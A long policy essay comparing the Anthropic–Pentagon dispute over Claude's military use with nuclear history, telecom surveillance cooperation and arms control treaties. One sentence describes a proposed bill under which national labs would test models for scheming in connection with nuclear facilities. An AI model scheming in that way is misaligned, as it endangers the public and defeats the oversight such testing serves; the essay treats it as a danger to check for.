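That difference matters more than he allows. In 1946 Congress was mostly deciding what to do with plants that the government already owned. To establish a similar monopoly over AI, Congress would have to take control of some of the most valuable companies in the country, and the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners.

### An imaginary bomb maker

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026), who works for the investment firm a16z, makes the case by asking readers to imagine that they are President Truman in 1945, facing an invasion of Japan that could cause millions of casualties. A private company called McBombalds, run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, calls to say it has two atomic bombs. It offers to demonstrate one in an uninhabited area, or to supply one with a kill switch that disarms it near a population center. The company will keep its own bombs and can turn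 off their kill switches. Torenberg thinks that if Amodei is right about AI, we are in this situation now.

Torenberg's story is effective partly because McBombalds is the only supplier, its product has one use, and it keeps its own arsenal. Changing any one of these details would make Truman's position look less desperate. For example, if a second company were selling bombs without the switch, he could buy those instead.

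The McBombalds kill switch resembles the trained restrictions that worried the appeals court majority, but it represents Anthropic's position poorly. Anthropic had allowed most military uses, while the switch rules out the one use that Truman wants.

The story also depends on a moral judgment about the real bombings. Torenberg says the McBombalds question is not easy to answer, but he describes the United States as having successfully used nuclear weapons to end the war. A reader who thinks it was wrong to destroy two cities may find the company's offer rather attractive, and it is close to what the Franck Report recommended. Some of the scientists really held this opinion, but in the story it looks arrogant because Torenberg gives it to a company with the power to enforce it.

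He draws a more modest conclusion than his story suggests. He says that anyone who objects to the government's attempt to control such a technology should explain why someone else deserves to control it. That is reasonable, but the government's supporters should likewise explain why the government deserves to control it.

### Industrialization and rival suppliers

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replied to Thompson that the cases differ in two respects. He also had in mind an earlier version of the argument by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that letting a startup develop superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

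The first difference Patel gives is that a bomb does one thing, while AI has thousands of uses throughout the economy. He compares AI with industrialization. The Industrial Revolution eventually produced chemical weapons and bombers, but free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, not by giving the state the right to requisition any factory or destroy any business that disobeyed.

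This is a little too generous as history. The US government ran the railroads during the First World War and seized dozens of plants and mines during the Second, usually because of labor disputes. It later returned the property to its owners. The industrial precedent therefore suggests that free societies do take over private companies in emergencies, for limited periods, and rely on narrower rules in peacetime.

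The other difference Patel cites is that Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors. The government can hardly claim it must override one company's rights to obtain a vital technology if it can sign a voluntary contract with another. The Pentagon's deals with other AI companies support his argument.

Patel agrees that a company should not be private if it alone could build the most dangerous systems and might use its lead to take over the world. His answer therefore depends on the number of capable suppliers, which people can check. Counting companies isn't enough, though, because a competitor gives the Pentagon no real alternative if its model is much worse or if it insists on the same exclusions.

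Patel concedes more to the Pentagon than some of Anthropic's supporters do. If he were defense secretary, he writes, he would probably have turned down Anthropic's contract, because an army should not depend on a technology that a company can withdraw. He gives the example of a hypothetical clause letting Elon Musk cut off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, if Musk decides that Congress has not authorized a war. Patel objects instead to the attempt to damage Anthropic's other business.

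### What a state will do and what it should do

Thompson told TBPN that his article was not meant to judge whether the government's actions were good or bad. When he called a private power base intolerable, he meant intolerable to those in power. He regretted leaving this out of the article.

Wiblin (2026), in a podcast episode about the dispute, argues that Thompson slips in his Stratechery article from describing how powerful people behave to prescribing how the rest of us should react. The criticism has some merit, since Thompson tells Anthropic to align itself with reality and says he would rather the government held such power than Amodei. But advice to be realistic isn't quite the same as approval, just as saying that a mugger's victim may be wise to hand over the wallet doesn't imply that the mugger deserves it.

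If Thompson's prediction is right, Amodei should expect the government to retaliate. Whether he should therefore give in depends on how much he would lose by refusing and how much the two exclusions matter. No prediction can establish whether the government is entitled to retaliate, because that is a question about legitimate authority.

Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, and says he agrees with him. Luckey thinks that in a democracy elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the military operates. Even a simple contract term requires someone to interpret words such as "autonomous" and "defensive," and Luckey does not want a supplier to do it.

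Wiblin replies that democracy also requires that people be free to refuse work they object to. He cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favor letting AI companies restrict military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. The poll is a weak argument because majority opinion isn't law. His point about freedom is stronger but doesn't fully answer Luckey's concern, because a supplier that stays in the contract and enforces its own reading of the terms is doing more than refusing work.

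Both men's principles allow the Pentagon to end the contract and buy from someone else. They conflict only over whether it may also punish the company, and nuclear history helps very little with that question. Because of the 1946 monopoly, no private company ever became a nuclear power that the government had to tolerate or destroy. The history does show that Congress can take a whole technology out of private hands, but it contains no example of an official punishing a nuclear contractor for restricting how the government used its product.

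Wiblin also doubts that fear of a private nuclear power explains what the Pentagon did. He argues that a government with that fear would make rules for the whole industry, propose legislation, and try to keep the technology from leaking to China and stay on good terms with AI researchers. The Pentagon instead singled out one company while signing contracts with its competitors. This is good evidence about the Pentagon's motives in February and March, but Thompson's argument could still be a sound reason for some other policy.

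### A second Manhattan Project

Other people cite the building of the bomb as a model. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." His department later posted that the United States would win "the next Manhattan Project," as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports.

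Martin and Halina had already doubted the comparison because they found five features of the bomb project missing from AI. Physicists understood the principles of the bomb before the project started, the technical problem was well defined, the leading experts were mostly in one country and willing to work on it, the budget was enormous, and the threat of a Nazi bomb drove the work.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in 2019 prices. No earlier AI program came close, but by Thompson's figures the industry now spends far more than that every year. Poneman (2024) observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that this money is private, as are most of the experts and the technology. Spending is the one respect in which AI has overtaken the Manhattan Project, but it is also a reason not to copy the project, because lack of money no longer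 holds the research back.

The Genesis Mission, a federal program that combines the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies, shows how much the government's relationship with its contractors has changed. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, the government was in charge of contractors such as Chrysler and DuPont in the 1940s, while today it is more like the technology companies' tenant. DuPont's contract settled patent rights at the start, but an essay on the legal commentary site CAFE criticizes the Genesis Mission for having taxpayers fund research before anyone settles who owns the results.

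Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the main difference between AI and the atomic bomb is financial. He endorses a colleague's remark that the government could have halted the Manhattan Project without crashing the stock market. So much wealth now depends on AI that slowing it down would be far more painful, whoever controls it, and the history of the bomb doesn't help estimate how painful.

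Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that the United States should lead in this technology but prefer the Apollo program as a model, because it drew on society as a whole and was less narrowly focused. Comparing their essay with the Commission's proposal helps test how a program should be organized, but not whether such programs usually work, because the Manhattan Project and Apollo were both crash programs that succeeded.

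Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misguiding AI policy. She thinks commentators have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who has command, how safety works, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. In her view, the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a program whose purpose is to race.

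Gibbons finds the comparison partly helpful on the question of command. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, and the heads of AI companies also make decisions that could affect millions of people. The harm comes about differently, since other people may misuse a model after a company releases it, but in both cases one person has enormous responsibility. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and that some members of Congress want to limit it.

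The nuclear system, Torenberg's model, fits awkwardly with his argument that the government is the safer holder of a dangerous technology, because that system gave the final decision to one official, with less oversight than many Americans want. Moving control of AI from a chief executive to a president would put an elected official in control, but it would not by itself make the power less concentrated.

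### Fund it, take control or stay independent

People have drawn three main lessons from this history. Each relies on different cases, and on conditions that may not hold for AI.

| Lesson | Main source case | Condition that helped then | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the research | ARPA's computing office | Few companies would pay for such open-ended work | Companies spend far more than the government |
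| Take control | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | The government already owned the plants, and the material was scarce | Companies own the models, and software is easy to copy |
| Keep research independent | MIT and Stanford after 1969 | The universities could manage without the laboratories | Anthropic has other customers, but the government can make it harder to keep them |

The case for public funding is weakest where companies already spend heavily. It is stronger for work they have little commercial reason to do, or that they shouldn't do alone, such as testing their own products for dangers.

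Support for taking control of AI companies no longer comes only from people who sympathize with the Pentagon. In March Siegler wrote that anyone who took the nuclear comparison seriously should want the government to run AI production, and that nobody serious was proposing this. In November the journalist Spencer Ackerman proposed it from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Ackerman starts from a comparison similar to Thompson's, but he considers the companies' growing role in the security state part of the danger and wants the public to take them over.

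Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central control or public ownership, and he offers this as a reason to be skeptical of such calls. But governments sometimes did take control, and few people today would rather have left nuclear weapons to the market. To use the pattern as evidence against government control, Thierer would need to show how often taking control led to worse results than not taking it.

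A researcher or company that stays out to remain independent also gives up influence over what happens inside, a drawback the other two lessons don't have. The protesters who wanted MIT to keep its missile laboratory understood this. A company can try to keep some influence by selling with restrictions, as Anthropic did, but then it is no longer independent of its customer.

The ATOMIC Act, which members of Congress Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced in 2026, borrows less from the nuclear past. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill would have the Energy Department's laboratories test the largest developers' models before release for nuclear dangers, such as giving instructions that could help someone build a weapon or scheming in connection with nuclear facilities. The government would not own the models or decide who could buy them. Since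 1946, the government has kept secret much of the information needed to judge whether an answer would help someone build a bomb, and the proposal relies on that control.

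## Telephone companies and government surveillance

Since 1945, officials have repeatedly asked telegraph and telephone companies for their customers' communications and assured them that helping was lawful. The government has also kept secret how it interprets surveillance law, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it is obeying that law. These cases help show how much the word "lawful" protects people in an "any lawful use" clause.

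### Thirty years of telegrams

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. In August 1945, two Army representatives went to New York to persuade the three main telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages in peacetime. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, obtained the Army's records of these meetings.

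ITT at first refused "very definitely and finally." Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the program illegal. The Army's representatives then went back to ITT and suggested it wouldn't want to be the only holdout. ITT gave in, on condition that the attorney general found the program legal, and RCA gave a similar answer. A 1934 law prohibited carriers from disclosing the messages they handled, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part.

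The committee found no record that the attorney general approved the program, SHAMROCK, in 1945, but it began within weeks. In 1947 the companies asked for a promise that nobody would prosecute them. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave it, but warned that he could not bind his successors. His office then asked Congress to relax the 1934 law to make the program clearly legal, but backed off when the Senate seemed likely to debate the matter openly. The government kept the program going for another 27 years.

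SHAMROCK became a greater threat to the companies' customers as telegrams became easier to search, even though the companies were handing over much the same traffic as before. At first, Army staff sorted paper tapes by hand to find foreign messages. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, and the NSA, which by then ran the program, could search copies electronically for the names of Americans on its watch lists, including opponents of the Vietnam War. In the last years of the program, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

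No executive could remember his company asking the NSA what it did with the telegrams. *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999) describes an argument about this between Snider, who investigated the program for the committee, and Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director. Tordella insisted that the companies had acted out of patriotism and were not responsible for how the NSA used the messages. Snider replied that they had given the government the means to use the messages however it wanted.

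Snider nevertheless recommended keeping the companies' names secret. The committee's chief counsel disagreed because he thought the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. The committee published the names over President Gerald Ford's objection. Antiwar protesters sued, but their case failed after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court.

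In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to approve foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. Companies could then ask for a court order or a written certification instead of relying on an official's word. In 2001 the NSA began collecting Americans' communications without the court's approval, two years after Snider wrote that the reforms had worked and that the agency had become especially careful with those communications.

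### After September 11

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect the contents of some international calls and emails, along with bulk records of who had contacted whom. A 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General describes how the agency recruited companies, which the report identifies only by letter. The NSA told them taking part was voluntary. Companies A, B and C agreed within days, and A and B had already contacted the agency to offer help after the September 11 attacks.

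Others were more cautious. Company D gave limited help for part of 2003. Company E's chief executive agreed to supply call records, but its general counsel decided against it. Company F stayed out because it feared legal liability. Company G's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, and the NSA dropped the request because it did not want to share the secret with anyone else. The draft describes no retaliation against any of these companies, though an agency's own watchdog might not have recorded it. The popular picture of Qwest as the only company that refused is too simple.

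The NSA sent the companies 147 letters between 2001 and 2006. Most cited the president's authorization and the attorney general's opinion that the program was lawful. In March 2004, however, Justice Department lawyers concluded that FISA prohibited the bulk collection of internet records. The White House counsel signed the next authorization in place of the attorney general, and the NSA's letters cited the counsel's approval instead. The president halted the internet collection a week later. In July a FISA court order restored essentially the same collection. In the government's view, the practice had gone from illegal to legal in four months, and the public had no chance to object.

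Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, discovered another part of the surveillance. His documents showed that AT&T had installed equipment that copied internet traffic and sent it to Room 641A, a locked room that Klein believed the NSA controlled. Tech Policy Press calls this evidence that the NSA and AT&T conspired to carry out mass domestic wiretapping. The documents are strong evidence that AT&T copied the traffic, but they don't show how much of it the NSA kept or read.

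The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued AT&T in January 2006, and customers brought dozens of similar cases against phone companies. A federal judge refused to dismiss EFF's case on state secrets grounds. Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act, which President Bush signed on July 10, 2008. The act required courts to dismiss such cases if the attorney general certified that a company had received a written request describing the program as authorized by the president and lawful. The NSA's letters met that requirement. The judge dismissed the cases in 2009, so no court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

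### Qwest's refusal

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a Denver phone company. A lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, told reporters that the government had asked for customers' phone records in 2001 without a warrant. According to CBS News, the lawyer said AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth complied, although Verizon and BellSouth disputed such reports. Fox News reported the lawyer as saying that Nacchio refused because officials did not want to use "any legal process." Truthdig, drawing on reporting by *USA Today*, says the NSA told Qwest it was the only holdout among the big phone companies. The Army had used the same argument on ITT in 1945, and ITT gave in within three days.

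Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) reports that, according to his court filings, he turned down an NSA request on February 27, 2001, and Qwest then lost government contracts. Fox News had dated his refusal to after the September 11 attacks, more than six months later. There may have been two requests, but the government redacted the details from the court documents, so outsiders can't check. In July 2001, the NSA gave other companies a contract that Nacchio had expected Qwest to get, but Qwest could have lost it for other reasons.

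In April 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio on 19 of 42 counts of insider trading, and the court later sentenced him to six years in prison. Prosecutors had accused him of selling $52 million of stock while he knew that Qwest's prospects were worse than investors believed. Part of his defense was that he had expected secret government contracts to improve those prospects. According to Boulder Weekly, Nacchio would not have been allowed to raise the retaliation claim if he had testified. Former Qwest executives told the jury that his optimistic forecasts conflicted with deep concerns inside the company.

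The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether the NSA retaliated, and proof of retaliation would not make Nacchio innocent. Anyone who cites Qwest as a warning to AI companies should treat the lost contracts and the conviction separately. Anthropic's case is much better documented, because the government announced its measures publicly and a federal judge found that some of them were punishment.

### The secret meaning of "relevant"

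After *The New York Times* exposed the NSA's warrantless surveillance in December 2005, one provider no longer wanted to hand over bulk phone records unless a court compelled it to, according to the NSA Inspector General's draft report. The government therefore sought a new legal basis for the program from the FISA court, which issued the first order in May 2006.

The order relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that nearly every American's call records were relevant because some of them might prove useful later, and the court agreed in secret. The statute was public, but few people knew how the court had interpreted it. The NSA still got the same records after the company got the legal process it wanted. Demanding a court order protects customers only if the court is willing to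 refuse, which is less likely when it hears only from the government.

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. Two federal judges soon reached opposite conclusions about whether it was constitutional. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It held that "relevant" could not be read to cover everyone's records and that Congress had never authorized the program. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific search term.

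The table brings these episodes together. Some of the companies that the draft identifies by letter may also appear under their own names.

| Company | Response | Legal authority offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union, RCA and ITT, 1945–75 | Complied, ITT after refusing once | Officials' assurances | Senate exposed them; lawsuit failed |
| Companies A, B and C, 2001–07 | Complied | Letters citing the president's powers | Congress granted immunity for such help |
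| Company D, 2003 | Gave limited help | Similar letters | Later helped only under FISA |
| Company E, 2002–03 | Agreed, then declined | Similar letters | No known penalty |
| Companies F and G, 2002–03 | Did not take part | F asked for an attorney general's letter | No known penalty |
| AT&T, from 2001 | Complied, by Klein's evidence | Secret at the time | Customers sued; Congress ended the cases |
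| Qwest, 2001 | Refused | None, by Nacchio's lawyer's account | Lost contracts; retaliation unproved |
| Phone companies in the bulk records program, 2006–15 | Complied | Secret court orders | Congress ended bulk collection |

Companies that complied suffered embarrassment and legal bills but no lasting penalty, so the law gave them little reason to protect their customers. The table doesn't show how often cooperation goes wrong, because it leaves out the far more common case in which a company obeys an ordinary warrant.

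### What a promise to obey the law is worth

OpenAI's published terms for its Pentagon deal originally tied the handling of private information to existing authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333. That order, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection overseas, and no court supervises collection under it. Techdirt, a technology news site, argued that OpenAI had in effect adopted the intelligence agencies' definitions. For example, if the NSA targets a foreigner and also sweeps up Americans' messages, it calls them "incidental" and can keep many of them. The government doesn't call that mass surveillance, though an ordinary reader might.

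*All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, gives a similar example. Shortly before Snowden's disclosures, the director of national intelligence denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. According to the post, agencies use "collect" to mean searching a database and "gather" to mean building it. The director gave more than one explanation for his answer, so the special definition may not be the real reason for it.

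Techdirt wrote before OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance, so its criticism of particular clauses may be out of date. Its broader objection applies to the new wording too, because someone has to decide what "domestic surveillance" means. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel draws the same lesson from the phone records program. He thinks it would be extremely naive to accept the Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is already illegal, since no government calls its own programs mass surveillance.

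This history is a good reason to distrust secret legal interpretations, but it doesn't establish what the Pentagon planned to do with Claude. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. His argument depends on how strong those restrictions are, and Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about that.

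### Altman, Amodei and the data market

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that his company's deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI said it was confident of this partly because existing law heavily restricts what the Pentagon may do at home, and because the Pentagon itself considered such surveillance illegal. Amodei thought the law lagged behind AI. For example, he wrote, the government could lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

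Both men can be right if they mean different things by "surveillance". The government generally needs a court order to wiretap an American at home. It doesn't think it needs one to buy data about the same person from a data broker, a company that collects personal information, often from phone apps, and resells it.

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains how this gap arose. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies argue that these rulings cover only data they compel a company to produce, not data they buy. Astral Codex Ten treats some phone location data as an exception to the government's freedom to use what it buys, but on the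 agencies' reading there is no such exception.

Just Security cites reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several military branches bought access to a database that adds over 100 billion internet records a day. *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* reports that FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed to Congress on March 18, 2026, that the bureau buys Americans' data, including location histories. Amodei's description of current practice is therefore accurate, although the Supreme Court could still decide that such purchases require a warrant.

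Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises the related question of why the two sides fought over writing down an exclusion for mass surveillance if it is unlawful and "any lawful use" already excludes it. The Pentagon may have objected to a supplier having any say at all. But *The New York Times*, as quoted by Techdirt, reported that the final sticking point was the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. That suggests the exclusion would have prohibited something the Pentagon considered legal and wanted to be able to do.

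According to the same report, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, which complicates comparisons between Anthropic and Qwest. Section 702 of that law lets agencies demand foreigners' communications from American providers, including messages that Americans sent to those foreigners. Anthropic was therefore ready to help analyze the kind of data that the phone companies had been criticized for handing over, but would not agree to the use of Claude on data that the government buys.

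### Whose job it is to set the limit

EFF supported Anthropic's refusal but thought it was a poor way to protect privacy, because companies and officials were settling the public's rights in contract negotiations. EFF wants Congress and the courts to set the limits, and quotes Amodei agreeing that "it is Congress's job." ACLU lawyers have also called for Congress to intervene.

Congress has been slow to act. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the collection continued. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FISA court had approved a one-year certification in March, so the program can probably continue until March 2027. In November, EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require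 a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and to stop agencies from buying data to get around the law.

Another weakness of legislation is that a court can interpret it in secret. For the phone records program, a secret court interpreted Section 215, an act of Congress, in a way that few readers would have guessed. The USA FREEDOM Act addressed this by requiring the government to consider publishing the court's important opinions and by letting outside lawyers argue before the court in significant cases. A law on AI surveillance would need similar provisions, or agencies could again rely on a secret interpretation.

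Thompson, who made the nuclear argument against Anthropic, also wants new laws. In his Stratechery article, he writes that AI removes the practical difficulties that used to limit surveillance, and that he understands the appeal of Anthropic's objection. But like Luckey, he wants elected officials rather than company executives to set the limits. Birchtree, a technology blog, replies that Congress has passed no laws on military uses of AI, so a company that defers to the Pentagon is deferring to a department's demands. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, is unhappy with either the Pentagon or a company writing the rules.

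Thompson also says one might have hoped the telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. This seems inconsistent with his main argument, since nobody elected telephone executives either. He could resolve the inconsistency by distinguishing what the companies asked for. Qwest, by its lawyers' account, wanted the government to use the court that Congress had created for such requests, while Anthropic wanted a limit that Congress had not imposed. Someone could therefore admire Qwest's stand and still think Anthropic went too far.

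Companies also had less opportunity to resist once the government had court orders. The FISA court noted in an August 2013 opinion that no company had challenged an order in the bulk phone records program. Yahoo fought different surveillance demands in 2007 and 2008, but the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and it lost.

### Holding the data and analyzing it

The main difference between the telephone companies and Anthropic is that the telephone companies held the data, while Anthropic supplies a tool for analyzing it. Qwest's refusal left a gap in the NSA's database covering parts of 14 states, according to Truthdig. After Anthropic refused, the government still had all the data it had bought and could look for another model to analyze it. Patel expects openly released models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, so a refusal by every leading company might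 only delay it.

But analysis may now be scarcer than data. Patel estimates that having a model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. His figure covers only the analysis and assumes the government could get the footage. Still, it illustrates why an AI company's help matters even though the company hands over no records. Electronic searching similarly transformed SHAMROCK without any change in what the companies supplied.

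Language models could also weaken the rules that protect Americans in data the government already has. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of intelligence reports that replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1." An analyst normally has to file a request to learn the name, but a model might infer it from context and leave no record. Rules on searching for Americans depend on an analyst typing in a name or email address, but a model could answer a question such as who is organizing a protest without either. These are predictions, since the government has disclosed little about how it uses models on such data.

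The difference also affects blame, because the telephone companies owed their customers confidentiality and much of the criticism of them rests on that duty. Anthropic has no such relationship with a stranger whose location history the Pentagon buys from a broker. In this respect Anthropic is more like IBM's German subsidiary, whose machines sorted records that the state had gathered. The telephone precedent applies more directly to people's conversations with Claude, which Anthropic holds and the government can demand, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was not about those conversations.

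## Arms control agreements

Even if every American AI company had refused the Pentagon's terms, rival governments could still have used their own companies' models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Supporters of an AI treaty therefore look to arms control for a precedent.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman uses a standard 1961 definition of arms control, which covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. The results of these efforts vary widely, so the lesson for AI depends heavily on which one a speaker has in mind.

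### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a board of consultants gave the US government a plan to put atomic energy under international control. Its members included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and an executive of the chemical company Monsanto, according to an introduction to the US State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw the work.

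The board did not think inspectors could police national nuclear programs. According to a history from Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the board proposed that an international authority own all fissile material instead. If no country could legally run a uranium enrichment plant, finding one would prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. The board had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it, according to a history of the bomb published by OSTI, an Energy Department office. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet and refused to give up its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for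 Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were enough to defeat the plan because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

People who apply this failure to AI usually blame the terms. Hatz cites a 2025 analysis by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. They warn that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. That advice is sensible, but it assumes the Soviet Union might have accepted a fairer plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, months before the board met, and he may well have rejected any version. If so, Baruch's terms did not decide the outcome, and the plan's failure is poor evidence about how to write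 an AI treaty.

### Three inspections or seven

By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore have to visit some of the sites, and the Soviet Union feared that they would spy.

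In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. He offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials also disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

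Neither side compromised enough, so negotiators left underground tests out. That removed the need for inspections, and they finished the treaty after only 12 days of talks in Moscow, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The two countries kept to it, apart from some underground tests that leaked radioactive material, and fallout in the air dropped sharply.

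The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, which the treaty allowed. The treaty lasted partly because neither side had to give up anything it badly wanted. Optimists can cite it as evidence that states should start by restricting what they can already observe, but pessimists can reply that states will then move the dangerous activity where nobody can observe it. AI developers might do this by splitting a large training run into smaller ones.

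### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. The five that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any and in return could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the UN helped set up in 1957, checks whether countries keep the second promise. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. These are roughly the methods that the Acheson–Lilienthal board considered inadequate in 1946.

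The board was partly right. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors, but it ran a secret weapons program at undeclared sites. The agency uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since given inspectors wider access. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Still, Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. It is hard to say how much the NPT contributed, since some countries gave up weapons programs because they relied on American protection or because Washington threatened to withdraw it. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. James Cameron's *What History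 Can Teach* (2020) similarly describes Cold War arms control as partly a tool for containing challenges to the superpowers' dominance. On this reading, the United States and China might agree to keep the most dangerous AI away from everyone else well before they agree to limit their own.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, was more ambitious on paper because it banned an entire class of weapons for every member, including the superpowers. But it did not provide for inspections, and a country that suspected another of cheating could do little more than complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

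The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

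The convention failed to stop this program because cheating was valuable, easy to hide and unlikely to bring punishment. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, so even an inspector might have struggled to prove a violation. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections, saying inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets.

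### What each episode recommends

Each of these episodes suggests a different AI policy, and each recommendation depends on an assumption that people who cite the episode often leave out.

| Episode | Advice for AI | What the advice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Don't ask rivals to accept one country's lead | Fairer terms could have succeeded |
| Test ban, 1963 | Limit only what others can observe | The unobservable part matters less |
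| NPT, 1968 | Create an inspection agency | Inspectors have something physical to count |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Don't rely on promises nobody can check | Nothing but monitoring would deter cheating |

It is hard to say which episode AI most resembles because "limits on AI" can mean at least two things. A limit on training the most powerful models resembles the NPT, since training takes many specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of power. A limit on how people use a finished model is closer to the biological weapons ban, because anyone with a copy can run it on far less equipment, and the copy doesn't show how they use it.

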